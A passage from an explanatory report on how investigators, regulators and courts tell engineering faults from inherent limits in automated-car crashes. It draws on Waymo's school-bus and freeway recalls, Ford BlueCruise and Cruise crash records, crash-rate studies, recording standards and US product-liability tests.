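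Even good video of a crash is not enough to explain why an automated car swerved without access to its software. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reconstructs a real crash in which an automated car met an oncoming pickup on a country road, swerved across the centre line, left the road and rolled over. The researchers had video of the crash but not the car's planning software, so they wrote a simple stand-in. It left the road as the real car had, and its path went out of bounds 0.4 seconds after the pickup passed, so a correction had to arrive within that time to keep it on course. The real software could have produced the same swerve for a different reason and left a different amount of time to correct it.

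## Patterns across a fleet: repeated failures, recalls and crash rates

Reconstructing a crash requires logs and software that manufacturers rarely release. Repeated failures are easier for outsiders to find, because the cars in a fleet run much the same software, and police and passengers can see, and street cameras can record, several cars making the same mistake.

Repeated failures alone are weak evidence of negligence, since an inherent limit also produces them. In October 2025, when NHTSA began looking into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, an error that occurs once in a million miles would happen about twice a week, whatever its cause.

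Knowing where and when the failures happen helps more. If lack of time is the cause, failures should cluster in scenes where something appears suddenly, as the child did in Santa Monica. Lack of time is a poor explanation when cars keep failing in one kind of scene while standing still or with seconds to spare. Failures that begin with one software release and end with the next are also unlikely to come from an inherent limit, because the same hardware did better before and after.

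But an update can also reduce one kind of failure by moving the trade-off setting. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 of every 1,000 buses that are loading children, and needlessly stops for 50 of every 1,000 that are merely parked. After an update, it illegally passes only 5. If the cars still stop needlessly for 50 and take no longer to decide, the engineers have removed a fault or found a better method. If needless stops rise to 200, or the cars now wait longer at every bus, the update may only have moved the setting. Outsiders usually see only the illegal passes, because cameras on school buses record them and nobody counts the needless stops.

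Even if a better method fixes the errors, they may have been unavoidable until someone invented it. How long the repair took is a useful clue. If engineers fixed the problem within weeks on unchanged hardware, they probably used methods they already knew.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. In November 2025, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo, saying its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, an average of 1.5 times a week. One car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

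The district had video from cameras on its buses. Some cars never stopped, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some passed the bus's first stop arm, halted abruptly alongside, then passed the second. Others stopped, then drove around the bus a few seconds later.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and described the fault in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the road.

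The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer gives getting out of the way priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

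On this account, the cause was an engineering fault. The cars had detected the bus and were stopping or had stopped, so they had enough time. A longer wait might not have helped, since a car whose software classifies it as blocking a bus could still decide to proceed ten seconds later. The repair did change the trade-off between blocking a bus and passing it, but the law already gave priority to not passing.

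This account is Waymo's own, and it doesn't fit every incident. It describes cars that stopped and then drove on, so it can't explain a car that never slowed for a bus. It also doesn't seem to fit the Atlanta incident that led to NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming from a side street on the bus's right, crossing in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turning left past the stop arm. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. A blocked view is closer to an inherent limit than a wrong priority is, but it doesn't show that the car lacked time, because the car was pulling out of a driveway and could have waited.

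### Repeats after the repair

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The article on the Atlanta explanation gives the cut-off as 17 November, but the district's letter uses 5 November, when the rollout had just begun. Some of the five violations may therefore have involved cars still running the old software, and those would not be evidence of whether the repair worked.

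That can't explain the violations in January. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by the middle of the month. One of the new violations took place on 12 January, eight weeks after the rollout ended.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs that incident from video. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of East Oltorf Street. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed while the car waited. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while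 the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

The car stopped and requested help, as it should when its software is uncertain, but a human assistant gave it wrong information. The accuracy–speed trade-off can't excuse this error, because it applies to errors caused by not waiting, and the car waited. The incident also doesn't show that the November repair failed, since the car stayed stopped until the assistant told it there were no signals. The assistant made the error, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a car past a loading bus. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the assistant could see.

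Cars in Austin committed the same violation for at least two different reasons. Fleet counts group failures by what the car did, so they make the January incident look like another repeat of the same fault.

### How far the inquiries have got

NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA is using it to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

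Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software repair, but this doesn't prove that the repair failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year had passed since. If 40% of the incidents fell in those two months and 60% in the roughly nine months of school that followed, the monthly number would have dropped by two thirds, even before allowing for any growth in the fleet. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet found that the repair was inadequate.

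The NTSB's investigation is also open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He roughly estimated that Waymo's record at school buses was dramatically worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten. Waymo has said it wants to do better than human drivers. Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, so Waymo's 19 violations would be under 0.3% of that total. These figures can't settle how Waymo compares with human drivers without a count of the stopped school buses its cars encountered.

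NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number, and for the exact software version in each incident. Together they would give a failure rate for each release, much better evidence than a list of violations. A sharp rise in September and a fall in November would support Waymo's account. If the rate was about the same before the August release, the faulty predictions could explain only a small part of the problem.

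The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Agreeing would have narrowed the operational design domain for a few hours a day and prevented many of the later violations, whatever was wrong with the software. A maker can plausibly say that the first failure surprised it, but once the failure has recurred, the maker also has to justify keeping its cars in the same conditions.

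### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 show how a maker describes causes when it has to do so in writing. On 20 April, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water. The fault was therefore in how the car responded to what it had detected. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

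The closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in six events in April. For seven more in May, it gave two possible causes, which could overlap: the cars missed the construction zone, or they put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. A car that misses a line of cones might need a better detector or more time, but one that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else has the wrong priorities. Waymo did not say how many May events each cause explained.

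The form's "Description of the cause" field is empty in all three reports, although Waymo explained the school bus fault under another heading. Waymo did not blame a lack of time in any of the reports.

| 2026 | Cars entering closed freeway lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 events | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 events | Restricted freeway driving again; new software in June |
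| 1 October to 6 November | 8 events | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 events | Halted freeway driving nationwide after California's ban |

The June software also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Cooper and Levy recommend this cautious response to uncertainty, but it did not end the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's latest recall filing, in which the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after that update, three more cars entered coned-off lanes. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no permanent remedy at the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these autumn events.

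Koopman sees Waymo's trouble with floods, school buses and construction zones as three failures of the same process, in which Waymo makes a quick fix, keeps driving and then has more incidents. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks whether the repairs are difficult because Waymo switched to end-to-end machine learning, where engineers can't simply rewrite one rule. If so, the failed repairs might mean that the problem is close to the limit of what known methods can solve. That would help Waymo explain the errors, but it would also be a reason to have stopped driving on freeways sooner.

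Waymo's second November recall involves a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Software can store an officer's last signal for a few seconds, just as Uber's software could have stored where Elaine Herzberg had been walking. This weakens any argument by a maker that the failure reflects an inherent limit because no sensor can see through an obstruction.

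### Bugs in open driving software

Waymo's code is private, but researchers can read every change to Apollo and Autoware, the two main open-source driving systems. Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 16,851 changes, found 499 bugs and sorted them into 13 root causes. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,331 repairs to the same two systems in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Some kinds of bug recurred, and many of the repairs concerned path planning, the flow of data between modules, or configuration.

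An ordinary programming error is therefore a realistic possible cause of a crash. But these studies can't show what share of crashes such errors cause. They count bugs that developers found and fixed, many of which could never have caused a crash, and a company that runs a commercial fleet may test its software more thoroughly than an open project does.

### Crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its researchers had to make the two crash rates comparable (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), because companies have been required to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to anyone.

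The researchers took company reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no crash had really occurred. That left 736 crashes. They judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% qualified, including 64 in about 50 million miles of Waymo driving without human supervision.

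That is 1.3 crashes per million miles. At the human rate implied by the 68% figure, the same distance would have produced about 200 crashes. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75% because of chance alone. The result also depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes to count, but if they had counted 50% more, the reduction would still be 52%. The 68% figure may even understate the reduction, because many people don't report crashes that they should.

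The results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so no crash rate can be calculated from the 50 comparable crashes the study counted for Cruise, a former competitor.

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and in its reply to worried parents in Austin it cited 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. For all injury crashes, Waymo has cited a smaller, fivefold reduction, or 80%, close to the 81% that IIHS found. The two results aren't fully independent, because IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

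### From the average to a single crash

A low crash rate can't show why a particular crash happened, because the rate is the same whether all of the crashes were unavoidable or none were. Suppose one fixable bug caused 20 of Waymo's 64 crashes. The fleet would still have had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but without the bug it would have had 78% fewer.

The human average is also a lower standard than the reference drivers used in reconstructions, so a fleet can do much better than that average and still make mistakes a careful driver would avoid.

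Some failures don't affect the crash rate. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school bus fault, so these statistics would not have shown it even if it had happened every day. Waymo's figure for pedestrian injuries helps show whether its cars are dangerous in general, but it doesn't explain why they drove past buses that were loading children, which is what parents in Austin were asking.

An average also combines many versions of the software. Koopman pointed out that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were driven by different software and had not predicted them. Waymo's recall report dates the behaviour to the August release, so the failures were new. The IIHS data end in 2024, so they can't include that release.

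By the same arithmetic, one fault, even a bad one, is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet as a whole is more dangerous than human drivers. If the faulty release had caused ten extra crashes over those 50 million miles, the reduction would have been 63% instead of 68%.

A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether it would be worth accepting automated cars that did worse in a few rare situations if they prevented many deaths overall. That is a good argument for keeping the cars on the road, but a poor defence of the school bus fault, because it assumes that the cars could not have been as safe overall without such failures. Waymo says that a software release introduced the fault and that its engineers had a repair ready within weeks of finding it.

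## Company records: what is logged, kept and disclosed

Waymo could trace its school bus failures to one software release because it knew what that release had changed. Outsiders learned the cause when Waymo described it in a recall filing. Internal records are the best evidence of whether engineers had good reasons for how they set a trade-off or never considered the trade-off at all, and the maker holds nearly all of these records.

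### What a careful maker would have on file

| Record | What a careful maker would write down | What would suggest carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Latency budget | Time allowed for each step from sensor to brake, and measured times, including the worst | Only an average, or a limit the car often exceeded |
| Threshold decisions | Settings the engineers compared, with missed hazards and false alarms under each | A single number with no alternatives |
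| Known-fault list | When someone found each fault, how serious it was, and who repaired it or decided not to | Serious faults left open without a reason |
| Test results | Failures as well as passes, with the software version | Tests that disappear after the software fails them |
| Safety case | The argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each step | An argument written after the cars were already on the road |

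A memo from before the crash shows what the engineers knew when they chose a threshold, while one from after the crash may have been written only to help the company's legal defence. Even a genuine, detailed memo can describe a bad decision, and engineers sometimes make good decisions without writing them down. But a company that can't produce any comparison of settings has little basis for claiming that it weighed accuracy against speed.

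Known-fault lists are the most awkward of these records for a maker, because they show that it looked for problems and knew about them. In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal documents from the robotaxi company Cruise in which staff worried that its cars might not take enough extra care around children. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority. A known-fault list is weak evidence of negligence by itself, since every complex system has known faults. The company's later actions are stronger evidence, including whether it kept the cars away from places where the fault mattered.

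### Three engineering standards

Existing engineering standards call for most of these records. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that freezes. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the design and testing must be. The maker of a car that drives empty can't lower a rating by assuming a driver would take over.

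ISO 26262 also requires engineers to work out how long the car has between a fault and the harm it could cause. If a frozen camera could lead to a collision within 0.5 seconds and the software takes 0.2 seconds to detect the fault, the car has 0.3 seconds left to reach a safe state. This latency budget applies only to faults, and the standard doesn't cover how well a system performs when nothing has broken.

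ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing. Engineers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, search for ones they haven't thought of, and set a limit on the remaining risk. If the risk exceeds that limit, they can improve the detector or restrict where and how fast the car drives. They also have to keep watching for new problems once the cars are in use.

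UL 4600, published in 2020, was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and Koopman led the work on its first draft. It requires the maker to write a safety case, which sets out its safety claims and the evidence for each, and to have it independently assessed. The maker must also track whether those claims are true on the road. Suppose the safety case assumes that the car confirms 99.9% of pedestrians within 0.3 seconds. If fleet data show 98%, the maker has to revise the safety case or change the car.

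Under these standards, handling performance limits is part of the engineer's job. ISO 26262 applies this only to timing and faults, but ISO 21448 is based on the premise that sensors and software will sometimes fall short. A maker that says no system can be perfect in a split second has therefore only described the problem that engineers are meant to address under ISO 21448. The maker still has to show what it did about that limit and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

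The standards have weaknesses as evidence, though. US law doesn't require makers to follow any of them, and a company can claim to follow them without publishing its work. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also leave makers considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a maker could follow the process carefully and still set a poor limit on risk.

### What a car can afford to record

Design records show what engineers intended, but investigators also need to know what the car did. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA wanted automated vehicles to record "all information relevant to the event" so that investigators could reconstruct a crash. Cooper and Levy doubt that this is possible. Logging takes computing power away from driving, and it is hard to put events from many fast components in the right order. Even a full set of inputs may not reproduce the crash, because the software doesn't always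 respond to the same inputs in the same way. They conclude that logs can't explain every crash, and that regulators should set logging standards before cars go on sale.

This argument is stronger for raw sensor data than for a record of the software's decisions. A single high-definition camera produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed video a second. Suppose the car also tracks 100 objects and stores 500 bytes about each, ten times a second. Thirty seconds of these records would take up 15 megabytes, as much data as the camera produces in less than a tenth of a second. Compressing the video narrows the gap, but a maker would struggle to argue that its car lacked the capacity to record the software's decisions.

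A minimum useful log would hold:

- the time at which each sensor reading arrived and each processing step finished, all measured on one clock
- each detected object's label, confidence score, earlier positions and predicted path
- the software version and the thresholds in force
- the path the software chose, and any emergency response it considered or withheld
- the steering and braking commands, and how the car actually moved
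- processor load, dropped frames, fault messages and any exchange with remote staff

Investigators could use the timings to check whether the car was short of time. They could then check whether more time would have changed its decision by looking at the detected objects and thresholds, as they could with Uber's log from Tempe. They would still want compressed video, because a list of detected objects wouldn't include a person the software never detected.

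An automated car can hold its logs in temporary memory and save them permanently when something goes wrong. California requires automated cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. But a recorder that saves data only after an impact would have kept nothing from Waymo's school bus violations. The recorder should also save data after hard braking, a request for remote help, or repeated changes in how the software classifies an object.

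### Two Ford crashes with gaps in the record

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how much data can be missing when manufacturers decide for themselves what to record. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph without braking. One person died in San Antonio on 24 February, and two died in Philadelphia on 3 March.

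Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. It is a Level 2 driver assistance system, not an ADS, so the driver remains responsible for spotting hazards. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the drivers. One was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

Each car had several recorders, and they left different gaps.

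| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise module | Nothing from the crash | Last 2 seconds, with one small image a second |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds of the driver's gaze | Last 5 seconds of the driver's gaze |
| Continuous BlueCruise data sent to Ford | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |

Ford suggested that the San Antonio module had lost power, but police photographs and video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB could not establish why the module had failed to record. In Philadelphia, the two seconds of data were not enough to show how the car ahead had moved before it swerved round the stopped vehicles. At 72 mph, the Ford covered about 65 metres in those two seconds. It would have needed about 75 metres to stop with hard braking at 7 m/s², so when the recording began, it was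 already too late for hard braking to prevent the collision.

By design, no recorder in either car stored whether the speed-limit feature was on or what speed limit it had detected. Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

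The NTSB traced these gaps to the lack of a federal rule. US regulations set standards for event data recorders, which store a car's speed and braking around a crash, but those standards don't cover automation. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but didn't add automation data, and in 2025 it dropped its plan to propose doing so. The European Union already requires recorders in new cars to store the state of safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. The NTSB has asked for US requirements since 2017, and in March 2026 it recommended them again for cars with Level 2 systems.

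The Ford crashes also show why companies should record their threshold decisions. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the software might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking unnecessarily could endanger the traffic behind. It said it designed its algorithms to "balance the risk of false detections and subsequent unnecessary braking events". The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off.

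Above a certain speed, Ford's cruise control would not slow for a stopped car. This reduced false alarms at the risk of missing hazards, and the choice may have been reasonable. But Ford also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, which included speeds where this limit applied. Automatic emergency braking was the backup, and Ford said it would not expect systems of that generation to react in such conditions. The NTSB agreed that the crashes were probably beyond what the car's emergency braking could handle. That supports Ford's account of the technical limit but doesn't explain why Ford set the hands-free maximum at 80 mph instead of 65. To defend combining the cruise control limit with hands-free driving at 80 mph, Ford would need figures for needless braking and missed vehicles at several cut-off speeds.

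### What makers must report after a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve an ADS or a Level 2 system. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
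| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, and it must update a five-day report if it receives important new information. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

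These rules work only if the company finds out about the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The data Ford's cars sent back did not show whether an airbag had deployed. Ford reported 35 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla, whose cars send back much more data, reported 2,439 in the same period, about 85% of all Level 2 reports. The NTSB inferred that other companies were probably missing crashes. Tesla drivers may also use their Level 2 systems more, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

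According to NHTSA, companies have also reported some driver-assistance systems as ADS and some ADS as driver assistance. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised the decision to drop tow-away crashes involving Level 2 systems from the reporting rules and called on the government to collect more data instead.

Even a complete report contains little information about the cause of a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the reports as an early warning that helps the agency decide what to investigate, and estimates that each takes about two hours to prepare. NHTSA declined requests to add near misses, total mileage and independent checks, partly because of the extra work and delay. It can ask for more information once it opens an investigation,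 and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

That approach makes sense for spotting patterns, but it leaves the public with little evidence about any one crash. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Those items are also the most likely to help an outsider tell an engineering fault from an inherent limit.

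### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In the Cruise case, the car recorded the crash well, but the company's reports left out the most important part, which was that the car had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

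Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had misjudged where the woman was when the car hit her and classified the crash as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over rather than staying where it was. A camera on the left of the car showed her feet and lower legs until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them.

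Lack of time could plausibly explain the first impact, because another car had thrown the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane with little warning, but it can't explain the dragging. Once the Cruise car had stopped, waiting would only have blocked a lane. Cruise had reason to avoid that, since city officials had complained for months that its cars were obstructing traffic and fire engines. But the software had been tracking the pedestrian just before the crash and could no longer locate her, which was a good reason to stay still.

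Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars the following month. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The new software keeps the car stationary after this kind of crash. The failure was rare, but it looks much more like an engineering fault than an inherent limit, because Cruise had a remedy within about five weeks on the same hardware.

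Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in those meetings. Staff tried to show it by playing the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted playback in some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, and had learned of the rest from another government agency.

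| Date | Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

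Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. All three penalties concerned what Cruise had failed to disclose, so none settled whether its pull-over rule was negligent.

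### Why makers' accounts need checking

Cooper and Levy cite Volkswagen's emissions cheating as a reason for distrust, but it resembles the trade-off excuse more closely than they point out. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. For about a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions when regulators asked for an explanation. In September 2015, it admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and only then turned the emissions controls fully on. Its earlier explanation had sounded plausible because road conditions do affect emissions.

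Inaccurate records at General Motors made a deadly defect harder to investigate. A faulty ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. General Motors concealed the defect for ten years, and at least 124 people died, according to figures Cooper and Levy cite. In 2006, one of its engineers approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Company investigators later struggled to understand why older cars failed and newer ones didn't, because the records showed the same switch in both. A maker of autonomous vehicles could cause the same confusion by changing a braking threshold without recording a new software version.

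These cases show why investigators should work from original data and dated documents rather than a summary the company prepared after the crash. They don't establish that any ADS maker is hiding the cause of a particular crash.

### The case for confidentiality

Makers have good reasons to keep records private. Competitors could learn from thresholds and test results that took years of driving to produce. Detailed fault lists could help someone trick or attack the cars, and street video shows people who never agreed to appear in it. In 2022, a California court let Waymo withhold parts of its permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, after the company argued that these parts were trade secrets.

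The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the records could make them worse. If every known fault can be used as evidence in a lawsuit, a company that keeps a candid list would look worse in court than one that never checked. Engineers may then stop writing faults down, or describe them too vaguely for colleagues to repair.

Most of these concerns are about publication, though, and a maker can show records to a regulator without publishing them. NHTSA already accepts confidential material, and in its order it tells companies to limit confidentiality claims to what the law protects. It won't keep most crash details secret, because similar information is widely available from the police. A maker could blur faces in a video and leave out source code while still giving a timeline of what the software detected and when it braked.

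A regulator with confidential access to the records may lack the staff or expertise to find what an injured person's own expert would find. Courts can let both sides examine records under a secrecy order, but only if the maker has kept them and hands them over. In the Benavides case against Tesla, for example, the two sides disputed what had happened to the crash data.

Candid fault lists are harder to protect. To encourage pilots and airlines to report mistakes, aviation regulators limit how they use those reports for punishment. Car regulators could give similar protection to reports of faults that a maker discloses promptly and acts on. The protection should not cover records of a fault that the maker knew about and ignored, since an injured person would need that evidence most.

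A maker could also prove that a document existed before a crash, without revealing its contents, by lodging a digital fingerprint of it (a short code calculated from the file) with an independent body. If the maker later produced an altered version, the code would not match. This would stop a maker from writing its justification for a threshold after the crash and backdating it, though it couldn't show that the engineers' figures were right. NHTSA considered proposals for tamper-evident records of this general kind in 2026 and ruled them outside the scope of its crash-reporting order.

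## What courts ask: negligence, design defect and proof

A person hurt by a self-driving car can sue the maker and demand logs and memos that no regulator has published. To win, they must show that this evidence meets a legal test. US courts use several tests, whose details vary by state, and these can lead to different outcomes for the same crash. A Florida suit over Tesla's Autopilot shows how they work in practice.

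### Two crashes that look the same

In two hypothetical crashes, driverless cars from different makers are each travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. Each car takes 0.4 seconds to respond, brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s.

One car spends half of that delay waiting for two more camera frames. Its engineers compared settings over many recorded drives and found that braking hard on a single frame would injure more people in rear-end collisions than it would save. The other car acts on the first frame, but a bug holds its braking command in a queue for 0.2 seconds. The first car would have stopped about 0.9 metres short without the wait, as would the second without the bug.

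To prove negligence, the pedestrian has to show that the maker's lack of reasonable care caused the injury. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a timing test costs $50,000, and skipping it leaves a one in 20 chance of a $5 million injury. The expected harm is $250,000, so skipping the test is careless.

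The maker of the car that waits has a good defense to a negligence claim because it compared the settings beforehand and chose the one that injured fewer people. A claim over the car with the bug depends on how easy the bug was to find. A simple timing test would have revealed a delay that occurs on every trip. But if the delay occurs only when a rare combination of programs overloads the processor, a careful company might have missed it, and the claim could fail even though the bug caused the crash.

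A design defect claim usually falls under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Courts then judge the product rather than the maker's conduct, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained in *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023). In the Autopilot case, Judge Beth Bloom, who sits in a federal court in southern Florida, set out Florida's two tests for a defect in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

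Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. An ordinary consumer doesn't know about frames or queues and would see only that both cars stopped equally badly. The test should therefore give the same result for both, so a maker could be held liable for a justified setting or avoid liability for a bug.

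Some courts limit the use of the consumer expectations test. Axelrad (2026) describes *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Model X and drove it into their mother. A California appeals court refused to apply the test because the mother hadn't shown that the car fell below the minimum safety that ordinary consumers assume. People may also have no settled idea of how quickly a driverless car should stop for someone 10 metres away, although the maker's advertising could give them one.

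Under the risk-utility test, the pedestrian must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. For the car with the bug, the alternative is the same software without the bug, which costs little and makes nothing worse. For the car that waits, acting on one frame would have prevented this crash but caused more injuries overall, so its maker should win.

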